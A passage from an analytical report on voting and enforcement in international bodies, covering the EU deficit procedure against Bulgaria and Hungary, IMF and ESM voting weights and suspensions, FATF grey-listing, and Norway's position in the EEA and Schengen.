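| Austria | Yes | July 2025 | 2028 | On hold |
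| Belgium | Yes | July 2024 | 2029 | On hold |
| Bulgaria | Yes | July 2026 | 2029 | Commission seeks finding of no effective action |
| Finland | Yes | January 2026 | 2028 | On hold |
| France | Yes | July 2024 | 2029 | On hold |
| Hungary | No | July 2024 | 2026 | Commission seeks finding of no effective action |
| Italy | Yes | July 2024 | 2026 | On hold; could close in 2027 |
| Poland | No | July 2024 | 2028 | On hold |
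| Romania | No | April 2020 | 2030 | On hold |
| Slovakia | Yes | July 2024 | 2027 | On hold |

"On hold" means that the Commission sees no need for a further step at present. In 2003 ministers claimed that judgement for themselves.

The Council gave Bulgaria until 15 October to present measures and limited the growth of its net spending in 2026 to 4.2 per cent. The Commission now expects growth of 10.7 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria*. The Commission also forecasts deficits of 5.0 per cent of GDP for Bulgaria and 7.3 per cent for Hungary, according to the Reuters report *EU-Kommission fordert im Defizitstreit Geldstrafe für Bulgarien* (Strupczewski, 2026). Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, told the European Parliament that both countries were "particularly serious cases of non-compliance" (The Sofia Globe, *Dombrovskis*,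 2026).

Finance ministers are due to vote on 11 December, according to BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance*. They must first decide whether to adopt a finding that Bulgaria took no effective action, though some Bulgarian reports describe the December vote as the vote on the fine. If ministers adopt the finding, the Commission has 20 days to recommend an amount. Dombrovskis expected a decision on the fine at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Digi24's *Bulgaria ar putea deveni prima țară amendată pentru încălcarea regulilor fiscale*.

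The fine would be at most 0.02 per cent of GDP, or about €25 million, and the Council could repeat it every six months. Spain and Portugal faced a rate ten times higher. The lower rate comes from the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the sanctions regulation, which would also abolish the two deposits. Negotiators were still working on the text in June 2026, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Alignment with the EU economic governance framework*, but Dombrovskis now cites the new rate as the applicable one, so the amendment has presumably passed. The maximum of 0.05 per cent applies at a later stage, when a state has also disobeyed a notice. Fakti.bg's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* reports that the reverse majority still covers the smaller fine, which would settle a doubt left by the 2024 reform.

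Hungary, outside the euro, faces no fine but could lose EU funds. In March 2012 the Council voted to suspend €495 million due to Hungary the following year, but it lifted the suspension in June, after Hungary changed its budget and before any money was lost. The Brussels Times reports that the Union has never suspended funds over a deficit, which is true in the sense that no country has lost any. Bulgaria now risks losing funds as well as being fined, and the funds could be worth far more than €25 million.

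### Did budgets change without fines?

A procedure can work without punishing anyone if governments adjust to avoid punishment or embarrassment, so the absence of fines is weak evidence that this one failed. But compliance has been poor. In 2016 the ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, counted 165 cases since 1995 in which an EU state had run a deficit above 3 per cent of GDP for a year. The rules excused 51 of these because of a recession, leaving 114 breaches. France had the most, with 11, followed by Greece, Poland and Portugal with 10 each.

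A count of breaches cannot show what deficits would have been without a limit. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), by the IMF economists Caselli and Wingender, estimated the spread of deficits that the same countries would have had without the 3 per cent limit and compared it with the actual spread. It found that the limit led to more deficits close to 3 per cent and fewer very large ones, but also fewer surpluses. That suggests the number influenced governments, including some that treated it as a target. The comparison does not separate the effect of the Council's votes from that of a well-known figure that voters, newspapers and lenders can check.

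*Fiscal discipline in EMU?* (De Jong and Gilbert, 2020) tests the procedure more directly. Using the figures available at the time, it examines whether euro states made larger budget cuts when the Council recommended larger ones, after accounting for the state of the economy and the public debt. For each extra 1 per cent of GDP in cuts that the Council recommended, governments planned additional cuts of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 per cent of GDP. Governments may not carry out all the cuts they plan, and a government that already intends to cut may negotiate a recommendation to match. Still, this is the best evidence that the steps before a fine have some effect.

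Individual cases support the same conclusion but do not prove it. Portugal was excused its fine in 2016 but received notice to cut that year's deficit to 2.5 per cent of GDP, and it cut the deficit to about 2 per cent. The number of states under the procedure fell from 24 in 2011 to none in June 2019, though economic recovery and falling interest rates accounted for much of the decline. Italy's deficit was 7.4 per cent in 2023, and the Commission now expects Italy to correct its excessive deficit in 2026, but much of the early improvement came from the end of an expensive tax credit for home renovation. Hungary entered the procedure on the same day as Italy, and its deficit is on course to be larger than when it entered.

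### Do voters protect each other?

Mutual leniency is the explanation that most directly concerns who votes. Seng and Biesenbender saw this weakness in letting states under the same discipline judge each other. A minister who spares a colleague avoids setting a strict precedent and is owed a favour. Recusal does not prevent this, because the same group of euro states hears every case and the favour can be returned later.

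If this had been the main force in 2003, states in or near breach would have supported the conclusions and states with sound budgets would have opposed them. Seven of the 12 euro states fit this pattern, four do not, and Greece is hard to place because its reported figures were wrong. France, Germany, Italy and Portugal had deficits above or close to the limit and voted for leniency where they could vote, while Austria, Finland and Spain had healthier budgets and voted against it. The Netherlands also voted against leniency, although its own deficit passed 3 per cent that year and the Council opened a procedure against it the following June. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg voted for leniency with budgets in or near balance. Small states may have had other reasons not to confront France and Germany, the two largest.

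A wider recusal rule would have blocked the conclusions that ministers unlawfully adopted in place of the Commission's plan, but the plan would still have failed and both cases would have stalled. If neither France nor Germany could have voted in either case, 50 votes would have remained, and a decision would have needed 34. The conclusions would have received 30. The notice would also have failed, because the four states that wanted discipline had 20. Excluding Italy and Portugal too would have left 35 votes and lowered the requirement to 24, still more than those four states had.

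Later votes suggest only weakly that the Council became less protective of governments. It adopted the findings against Spain and Portugal in 2016 and against Romania in 2024 and 2025, and it approved the fines over Valencia and Salzburg. But ministers vote only on what the Commission sends them, and the Commission will not send a proposal it expects them to reject, so their opposition would not appear in the voting record.

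The December vote on Bulgaria is a clearer test of mutual leniency than most. Of the 20 governments that can vote, six are under the procedure themselves. They represent about 46 per cent of the voting states' population on the Council's 2026 figures, well over the 35 per cent needed to block the finding. France and Italy could block it with any third government. They have some reason to, since a fine at the same rate would cost France about €600 million every six months. But the Commission has just put all six cases on hold, so the danger to these governments is not immediate. If they vote for the finding, that would therefore be only modest evidence against mutual leniency.

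### Explanations that do not depend on the voters

The Commission's own leniency explains 2016 better than anything about the Council does. Jean-Claude Juncker, then its president, said that year that the Commission had given France leeway "because it is France". The Commission still has a lot of discretion over timing. In June 2026 it knew that Hungary's deficit might reach 7 per cent of GDP but preferred to wait until the autumn, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. Bulgaria went from the opening of a procedure to a proposed finding of failure in under five months. Its prime minister, Rumen Radev, called this unfair when other governments were not reducing their deficits at all, as reported in The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). He also put it down to "purely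 procedural reasons", chiefly that Bulgaria's budget arrived late, just as the rules on fines changed.

This explanation concerns who proposes penalties. Even with different voters, the Council would have had no severe penalty to vote on in 2016, because the Commission had not proposed one. Proposing and voting are hard to separate completely, though, because the Commission can guess how governments would vote, and it depends on them for its appointments and for support on its other work.

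Another explanation is the penalty itself. Fining a government that cannot pay its bills makes the deficit worse and may alarm its lenders. Other euro states might then have to help with a rescue, so a voter with no fear of being accused could still reasonably refuse to support a fine. Dombrovskis accepts the point. According to Digi24, he said that very large fines had been meant to discourage breaches but had made enforcement unattractive instead. Bulgaria fits this account well because its debt is about 30 per cent of GDP and the proposed fine is tiny, so voters need not fear that paying it will cause a crisis. But Bulgaria is also small and new to the euro, so its case would also fit the explanation that the Union simply enforces its rules against states with little power. Bulgaria's case alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a fine on France or Italy would.

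The fiscal rules themselves have also made enforcement harder to defend. In 2002 Romano Prodi, then president of the Commission, called the Stability and Growth Pact "stupid" because it was so rigid, a year before his own Commission tried to apply it to France and Germany. Later reforms added exceptions, and the spending paths in use since 2024 leave extra room for defence. The Brussels Times reports that Belgium's spending is expected to grow by 2.2 per cent in 2026, under a ceiling of 2.5 per cent, and that the excess forecast for 2027 falls within the allowance for defence. Belgium therefore complies, even though the Commission forecasts that without new policies its deficit will be 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2028, level with France as the highest in the euro area. Ministers who let Belgium off would be applying the rule correctly, so stricter voters would reach the same decision unless they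 were willing to ignore the rule.

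## Financial bodies where votes are weighted, suspended or absent

The European Union can collect a fine only if the government that broke the rule cooperates. The IMF, the European Stability Mechanism and the Financial Action Task Force can enforce their rules more easily because each can withhold something the state wants. The IMF and the European Stability Mechanism lend money, while the Task Force publishes warnings that make foreign banks more careful about dealing with a country.

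### The IMF: votes bought with quotas

Each of the IMF's 191 members pays a quota, a sum that depends mainly on the size of its economy. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 units of quota, in the Fund's own unit of account, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Basic votes make up only 5.5 per cent of the total, so voting power depends mostly on quota. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, Japan and China about 6 per cent each, and dozens of small states less than 0.1 per cent each.

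Ordinary decisions at the IMF need a majority of the votes cast. A few, including changing the quotas, amending the founding treaty and expelling a member, need 85 per cent of the total votes, so any group with more than 15 per cent can block them. The United States is the only country that can do this alone, and it can therefore veto a redistribution of quotas that would end its own veto. The EU's member states have about a quarter of the votes and could also block these decisions if they acted together.

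Article XXVI of the Fund's treaty sets out what happens to a member that breaks its obligations, usually by failing to repay a loan. The IMF's *The Third Amendment* contains the current sequence, in force since November 1992:

1. The Fund may declare the member ineligible to borrow from its general resources.
2. If the breach continues for a "reasonable period", the Fund may suspend the member's votes, by 70 per cent of the total voting power.
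3. If it continues for a further reasonable period, the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, may expel the member. This takes a majority of the governors, holding 85 per cent of the total voting power.

Before 1992 the International Monetary Fund could declare a member ineligible to use its resources and later require it to withdraw, but it could not suspend the member's voting rights as an intermediate step. Before taking any of these three steps, the Fund must tell the member what the complaint is and let it answer orally and in writing.

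Article XXVI has no recusal rule, so the state concerned can vote against its own suspension. This hardly matters for a small debtor, but if the United States voted against its own suspension, the required 70 per cent of the total vote would have to come from the 83.5 per cent that other members hold, or about 84 per cent of their votes. Once the Fund suspends a member, that member's votes no longer count towards the total, so the United States could block the expulsion of any member except itself.

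A suspended member of the IMF loses its governor and cannot help elect anyone to the Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, though it may send a representative to Board meetings that concern it. It must still repay what it owes. Under the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, a suspended member likewise loses its rights but "shall remain subject to all obligations". The Bank's governors can suspend a member by a simple majority, and membership then ends automatically after a year unless the same majority restores it. At the IMF, by contrast, a suspended member remains in the Fund until an 85 per cent majority votes to expel it.

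Zimbabwe went through most of the IMF's sequence of sanctions for overdue debt. It fell behind on its repayments in February 2001, and the Fund declared it ineligible to borrow that September. The Fund suspended its voting rights in June 2003 and began the expulsion procedure in December. Zimbabwe made a large payment in 2005, shortly before the Executive Board was due to consider expulsion, and cleared its debt to the Fund's general account in February 2006. Its central bank had printed money to buy the dollars it needed, when inflation was already very high.

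The Board dropped the expulsion but did not restore Zimbabwe's votes until February 2010. Zimbabwe still owed money to a separate trust that the Fund runs for poor countries, and the Board was unhappy with its economic policies. Imposing or lifting a suspension takes 70 per cent of the total voting power, so members with just over 30 per cent can stop a state from regaining its vote even after it has paid. The G7 countries together have about 41 per cent. The Fund's rules do require a written explanation of what the state must still do.

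Losing its vote seems unlikely to have made Zimbabwe pay. It held less than 0.2 per cent of the votes, and it made the large payment two years after the suspension, when expulsion was close. This is only one case, but suspending a state's vote is probably a weak penalty when that vote rarely affected the outcome.

### The European Stability Mechanism: who can refuse a loan

Euro states created the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) in 2012 to lend to euro governments that can no longer borrow on affordable terms. The current treaty text includes Bulgaria as the 21st member (European Stability Mechanism, 2026). Each state has as many votes as it has shares in the ESM's capital. Germany has 26.5 per cent of the votes, France 19.9, Italy 17.5, Spain 11.6 and Malta 0.09. The argument for weighting is that some states have far more money at risk than others. Germany could have to pay up to €189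 billion, and Malta up to €632 million.

| Decision | Majority | States that can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a loan or pay an instalment | No vote against | Any of the 21 |
| The same, in an emergency | 85% of votes cast | Germany, France, Italy |
| Recover an unpaid capital contribution | 80% of votes cast | Germany |
| Call in capital to make good past losses | Over 50% of votes cast | None |
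| Remove a non-payer's votes | No vote taken | None |

The weights normally make no difference to lending by the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), because a single vote against can stop a loan. The borrower accepts a programme of reforms, the European Commission monitors it, and the ESM's directors must agree on each later instalment. The borrower can vote on its own loan but has little use for that vote, because blocking a decision would leave it without the money. In the deficit procedure, by contrast, blocking a decision protects the accused government.

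The ESM used this power in December 2016, when the Greek government announced a one-off payment to pensioners without consulting its lenders. The ESM put agreed debt relief on hold and released it within weeks, after Greece gave assurances about its budget.

The emergency procedure is for loans that one state refuses to approve. It applies when the Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability. The threshold then falls to 85 per cent of the votes cast, which leaves only the three largest of the 21 member states with a veto. The ESM also sets money aside in a special reserve to cover losses on the loan. In July 2015 newspapers discussed using the procedure to approve a third loan to Greece without the agreement of Finland, whose governing coalition was divided over the loan. Finland,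 which held under 2 per cent of the votes, eventually agreed. The ESM appears never to have used the procedure.

Smaller states can still combine to block a decision. If all 21 states vote, Spain and Belgium together hold 15.02 per cent of the more than 7 million votes, which leaves the others 1,400 votes short of the required majority. A blocking group that includes none of the four largest states needs at least five members.

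France's share of the votes in the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) is just under the 20 per cent needed to block an 80 per cent majority, so a small change in who votes can create or remove a veto. Bulgaria seems to have removed France's veto by joining, since France would have 20.06 per cent without Bulgaria's shares in the total. The ESM's governors decide disputes between a member and the ESM by the same 80 per cent majority, without counting the votes of the member concerned. In a dispute between Greece and the ESM, France would have 20.5 per cent of the remaining votes and could block the decision. A member that loses the dispute can take it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

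A state that fails to pay the capital it owes the ESM, or to repay most kinds of ESM loan, loses its votes automatically, without a proposal or a majority decision. It gets them back as soon as it pays, whereas Zimbabwe waited four years. An automatic rule suits this kind of breach because anyone can verify a missed payment. The other members also have a direct interest in prompt payment, since they must cover the shortfall when a state ignores an urgent capital call. The rule applies to the largest states too. If Italy failed to pay, it would lose its veto over emergency loans, and Spain's share of the votes would rise to 14.1 per cent, not quite enough for a veto.

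EU countries outside the euro can lend alongside the ESM but get no vote. Under the treaty, they are entitled to be informed and consulted, and to attend as observers. Deficit fines collected by the EU go into the ESM's reserve fund. The fine the Commission is seeking from Bulgaria would therefore go into a fund that helps to protect Bulgaria's own capital.

In 2017 the European Commission proposed turning the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) into an EU body, with the Council approving its decisions. *European Monetary Fund* (2018), a legal analysis of the plan, noted that even Germany and France would lose their vetoes, because the Council would decide by its usual qualified majority. The governments did not adopt the plan.

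### The Financial Action Task Force: a list without a treaty

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has no founding treaty, and its 40 recommendations, on matters such as how banks check their customers, are not law. The anti-corruption centre U4, in *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task Force*, counted 39 members. Indonesia joined in October 2023, bringing the total to 40. The members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council.

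Most of the world takes part only through nine regional bodies. FATF (2026) describes the whole network as more than 200 jurisdictions and observers. All are evaluated against the recommendations, and FATF's members decide which ones go on two public lists. The grey list covers countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses, and the black list covers those that FATF considers a high risk.

The FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 entries in June. On 30 October the members removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports no additions, which leaves 18. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the black list. None of these 21 jurisdictions is itself a member, although Kuwait belongs to a member, the Gulf Cooperation Council, and the British Virgin Islands is a territory of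 another, the United Kingdom.

FATF can grey-list even its own members, as it did with Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

### How a country gets on the list and off it

Assessors visit a country and grade its laws against the 40 recommendations and its results against 11 outcomes. The FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds that applied in the recent round of evaluations. A country came under review if, for example, it had 20 or more poor grades on the recommendations, or low effectiveness on at least six of the outcomes. A member or a regional body could also nominate a country because of a specific risk, and refusing to take part in a regional body was another ground for review.

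A country that received a poor evaluation had a year to improve. If it did not improve enough, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) drew up an action plan with it and asked its political leaders for a commitment. Four regional groups of experts carry out these reviews, and the country can argue its case to them face to face before the members meet.

The members then decide by consensus in the Plenary, which meets three times a year. U4 concludes that every member has a veto in practice, but a single member may find it hard to sustain an objection that no other member supports. According to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia at first opposed putting Pakistan on the grey list in February 2018 but later gave way, and Türkiye's objection alone did not prevent the listing.

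Removal from the list also takes consensus, after a successful visit to check that reforms are working, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). Syria and Yemen are still on the list because FATF has considered them too dangerous to visit, even though it decided in 2014 that both had completed their action plans.

The regional bodies are associate members of FATF. They attend the Plenary, join its working groups, see its documents and evaluate their own members. They can influence a grade long before the Plenary discusses it, but they are not part of the consensus. U4 found little public information on how much their views count, partly because FATF meets in private.

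Since 2025 FATF has also invited some countries to attend as guests. FATF (2025) named Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica, and Barbados, Namibia and Thailand attended in October 2026. Kenya was on the grey list at the time, so a listed country can now attend in its own right, though it still has no say in the decision.

### Russia's suspension

FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. It had already barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards, evaluations and membership in June 2022, and from project teams that October.

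FATF suspended Russia on the grounds that the war violated the organisation's core principles, not because Russia had failed an evaluation. FATF stated that Russia must still apply the standards and pay its contributions, and that it kept its rights in the Eurasian Group, its regional body. Russia therefore lost its vote but kept its duties, much as an EU state would under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, except that no treaty made Russia's duties legally binding. The members renewed the suspension in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

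Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to put Russia on its black list, a step beyond suspension, but the members have not done so. Suspension took away Russia's say over other countries. By listing Russia, FATF would have told banks everywhere to treat it as high-risk, and some members trade with it heavily.

### What listing does to a country

FATF cannot fine anyone or freeze an account. It does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to countries on its grey list, only to take the information it publishes about them into account. Any penalties or stricter checks come from governments and banks. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) notes that the EU and the United Kingdom draw on FATF's lists for their own. The EU's list covers only countries outside the Union, so in 2025 the EU added Monaco but could not add Bulgaria, although both were on FATF's grey list.

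*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold 2021), gives the best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing. It uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. On average, capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. The fall was roughly 3 per cent of GDP in each of three categories: direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and other flows.

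That is a very large effect for a list with no formal sanctions, and it may be overstated. Countries often enter the list during political or financial trouble that would scare investors anyway, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of that trouble from the effect of listing.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. Using records from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments, they estimated that a listed country received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number it sent. The drop was more likely in payments from countries with weak controls. Part of the loss could therefore be illicit money going elsewhere, which is an intended effect of the list. Both studies can be right, because one measures the value of capital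 and the other the number of payments. Together they make it likely that listing has some cost, but not that the typical cost is close to 7.6 per cent of GDP.

The evidence that listing changes laws is more consistent. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others. FATF's own figures, on the website of Madagascar's financial intelligence unit (SAMIFIN, *"Black and grey" lists*), also support this. By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them (76 per cent) had made reforms and left the process. But a country normally leaves only by making reforms, so the figure cannot show how many would have reformed without being listed.

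FATF, for example, put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024 and removed it two years later. In between, the country tightened bank supervision, improved access to information on who owns companies, and increased investigations and prosecutions, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

A United Nations report cited by U4 found that some African governments rushed legislation through under pressure, then did little to apply it because they lacked money, skills or political will. This weakens the optimistic reading of the 85 removals, since a visit soon after the reforms may be too early to show whether governments are applying the new laws.

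### The complaint that the list falls on weak states

Most FATF members are rich, and South Africa is the only African country among them. Critics cited by U4 argue that the members wrote rules to suit their own financial systems, that poor countries lack the staff to comply, and that a listed country has no formal way to appeal. Six of the 18 countries on the grey list after the October meeting were on the UN's list of least developed countries: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen.

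Poor grades explain much of why so many poor countries are on FATF's grey list, without any bias in the voting. Giles Thomson, FATF's president, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Countries that score so badly would fill the list whoever voted. The complaint is stronger when it is about what FATF chooses to grade. If a small, poor country has few effective controls but very little money passing through its banks, listing it does little to protect the international financial system.

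FATF partly conceded this in October 2024. Under criteria that apply from the new round of evaluations, FATF gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries with financial sectors above $10 billion, twice the earlier figure (FATF 2024). It leaves out least developed countries unless the members agree that they pose a significant risk, and those it does include may get two years to improve instead of one. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. In October 2026 it also agreed to tailor evaluations to what such countries can manage.

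FATF has changed which jurisdictions it judges, but not who decides. One argument for leaving decisions with the current members comes from Stephenson (2021), whom U4 cites, who warned that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote could weaken the standards. Under consensus the danger would be greater, since each listed country could object to its own listing. This is a good reason to exclude the state concerned, but a weaker reason to exclude some 160 others, most of which are not on either list and have as much to lose from dirty money as the members do.

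## States that accept decisions of a group in which they cannot vote

No treaty obliges the countries on the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to follow its standards, but Norway has promised by treaty to keep its market law in line with European Union law, on which it has no vote. Switzerland has made a similar promise about border controls, and Bulgaria and Croatia once did so about their banks. Only half of the parties to the Antarctic Treaty take decisions under it. These arrangements are the closest existing models for a state that joins an international regime knowing it will have no vote.

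### One postal law on its way to Norway

The European Economic Area (EEA) extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. All three belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), as does Switzerland, which stayed out of the EEA. The EEA agreement took effect in January 1994 and covers 30 countries with 450 million people, according to *The Committee’s main findings, assessments and recommendations*, the English summary of the Norwegian Government's 2024 official review. The agreement leaves out farming and fisheries policy, but the three states are expected to adopt nearly all new EU law on the single market.

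The EU's third postal directive, which ended the monopolies that national post offices still held on light letters, went through every stage of this process, including a refusal by Norway.

Norway can begin to influence an EU law while the European Commission is still drafting it. Article 99 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* requires the Commission to seek informal advice from EFTA experts, as it does from experts in the member states, and to send the EFTA states a copy of its proposal. Any party can then ask for a discussion in the EEA Joint Committee, where the EU and the three EFTA states meet. The Commission proposed the postal directive in October 2006. The three states still use this stage. They have commented on the Commission's plan for an EU Delivery Act, according to the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*.

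The Council and the European Parliament adopted the directive in February 2008. No Norwegian minister or elected representative took part in either vote.

An EU law does not bind Norway until the Joint Committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. The Storting Library's *The Storting and the EEA Agreement* (2025) explains that the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein must all agree to this. Any of the three states can therefore refuse a law, which keeps it out for all three. The Storting, Norway's parliament, must also consent if the law changes a statute, affects the budget or is especially important. The government normally has six months after the Joint Committee's decision to obtain this consent. If it needs longer, the decision applies provisionally unless the government objects.

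In April 2011 the congress of Norway's governing Labour Party voted to reject the EU's postal directive, against its leaders' advice and largely out of concern for rural deliveries. The following month the government told the EU that it did not want the directive in the EEA Agreement. A new government reversed the decision after the 2013 election. Most EU states had opened their letter markets by the end of 2010, but the directive was not properly part of Norwegian law until 2016, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*.

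### The price of refusing, and the lower price of waiting

Under Article 102 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area*, if the parties cannot agree to add an EU law to the agreement, the Joint Committee must look for another solution, such as accepting that existing national laws have the same effect. It has six months from the day it receives the matter, or until the law takes effect in the EU if that is later. If it has not made a decision by then, the part of the agreement that the new law directly affects is provisionally suspended six months later. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired.

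The three states need the EU's consent to stop a suspension, because the Joint Committee acts only by unanimity. The committee also assesses which part of the agreement the new law affects, and Article 102 does not say what happens if the two sides disagree about that. For the postal directive, the affected part would presumably have been the older postal rules. Refusing a banking law could do much more damage, because a state's banks could lose access to the EU market.

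The EU appears never to have let a suspension take effect. When Norway refused a law in 2011, the EU objected but waited for the politics to change. A government that dislikes a law can often postpone it without formally refusing.

Euractiv reports that the number of overdue laws has risen from 506 in 2014 to a record 671 in 2026. Some of the increase comes from the growing number of new acts. EFTA registered a record 807 in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. Routine acts can still be incorporated quickly. On 30 April, the EEA Joint Committee (2026) decided to incorporate a Commission measure from the previous December, and the decision was due to take effect the next day.

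Other delays are deliberate. Norway's government has said that the electricity market rules in the EU's fourth energy package must wait until after the 2025–2029 parliament, according to Energi og Klima's *EU-politiker Villy Søvndal om Norges EØS-etterslep*. Ministers blame the delay on high and unstable European power prices. Nicolas von Lingen, the Commission official in charge of relations with the three states, responded to talk of an inherent delay by saying that the agreement does not mention one. He called the backlog a legal and political matter.

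Delaying a law's adoption does not always prevent it from affecting a country's companies. Most rules in the EU's AI Act were due to apply in the EU from August 2026, but Norway had no corresponding law, as Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported. The law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act* notes that Norway missed its own target of late summer. The Act's transparency duties already affect Norwegian asset managers whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. Norway had still not adopted the Act when its government began consulting, on 30 October, on amendments that the EU had put into force in July, as Teige (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*.

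### Enforcement by a body of their own

The EFTA Surveillance Authority, not a vote of EU governments, decides whether Norway has broken EEA rules. The Authority has three members, one each from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It investigates, sends the government a formal warning and then a reasoned opinion, and can take the case to the EFTA Court, which also has one judge from each of the three states. The court can declare a breach but cannot fine a state.

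Norway cannot vote on the rules but helps appoint those who judge its conduct. This gives it less protection when the meaning of a rule is disputed, because the EFTA Court aims to interpret the rules as the EU's Court of Justice does, and that court has no Norwegian judge.

The separation is also harder to maintain now that EU agencies can issue binding decisions. Norway takes part in 32 of the EU's 48 agencies. In financial supervision, under the agreed solution, the EFTA Surveillance Authority issues the decision for the three states, based on a draft from the EU agency. The Norwegian Government's 2024 review recommends giving such powers to the Authority wherever possible. This arrangement protects Norwegian sovereignty, but if the Authority always adopts the draft, the agency in effect makes the decision.

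Independent enforcement can also protect citizens from their own government. In 2019 it emerged that Norway had for years misapplied EEA rules on taking welfare benefits abroad, and that courts had wrongly convicted dozens of people of fraud. Norway had no vote on the rules that should have protected them. But having a surveillance authority and a court did not prevent the error, which Norwegian officials, prosecutors and judges had all missed.

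According to an annex to the Norwegian Government's 2024 review, nobody can appeal a Joint Committee decision to a court, including a decision to add new law. The annex describes the committee as a political body for this reason.

### What two official reviews said about the democratic cost

The European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement contained 1,875 legal acts when Norway's parliament, the Storting, approved it in 1992. Norway has since taken on about 14,700 more, of which 8,479 were still in force in early 2025, according to the Storting Library. Many are technical and some replace earlier ones, so the total is a better guide to the volume of new law than to its importance.

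The EEA Review Committee's *Outside and Inside* (2012), the earlier of the two reviews, estimated that Norway had incorporated about three quarters of all EU legislative acts under its various agreements. Using the right of refusal had been proposed for only 17 of the more than 6,000 acts added to the EEA Agreement by then, and Norway had not yet used it. The committee called being bound without a vote the most problematic aspect of the arrangement. It described the democratic deficit as something Norway accepted in return for the benefits of integration without joining the EU, but judged the problems to be greater in principle than in practice.

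The 2024 review likewise found that Norway had a surplus of benefits and "a deficit in co-determination", and described the lack of political influence as a growing democratic problem. It reported few conflicts with the EU over 30 years and attributed this mainly to similar interests. However, a government that expects to gain nothing by refusing laws would also have few conflicts, so the low number does not show that Norway would have voted for the same laws.

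The 2012 review counted 287 EU matters put to a vote in the Storting since 1992, of which 22 divided the chamber. The Storting Library later counted 494, of which 75 did. If the two counts cover the same kinds of vote, the law became more contested, with the share of votes facing some opposition rising from 8 per cent in the first period to 26 per cent afterwards. Opposition parties seldom had enough votes to stop anything.

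Both reviews also found harm to debate in Norway. The EEA Review Committee wrote that there are few areas of Norwegian democracy where "so many know so little about so much". The 2024 committee criticised the government for declining to judge whether an EU law concerned Norway until the EU had adopted it, when it was too late to influence it. Better use of the consultation stage would help, though the committee expected influence to be greatest where Norway's interests match those of EU states and no member strongly disagrees. Consultation is least useful when Norway stands alone, but a vote would also be of little use then, because a single state rarely decides a qualified majority.

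### Schengen: accept the new rule or the agreement ends

The Schengen area has no routine passport checks at its internal borders. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein take part under association agreements. Their officials and ministers discuss draft rules with EU governments in a Mixed Committee, but only EU institutions adopt the rules.

Under Article 7 of the Swiss agreement, Switzerland has 30 days after being notified of a new measure to say whether it accepts. If acceptance needs parliamentary approval and possibly a referendum, Switzerland has up to two years to complete the process. If it refuses the measure or misses a deadline, the Mixed Committee has 90 days to find a way to continue the agreement. If the committee fails, the agreement ends three months after that. Continuing the agreement requires unanimity, so any EU government could block it. The agreement with Norway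 and Iceland has a similar clause.

A Swiss refusal to accept one measure on passports could end cooperation on police databases and visas. It would also endanger a linked agreement on which country handles an asylum claim. These consequences are much harsher than those under Article 102 of the EEA Agreement, which limits suspension to related rules.

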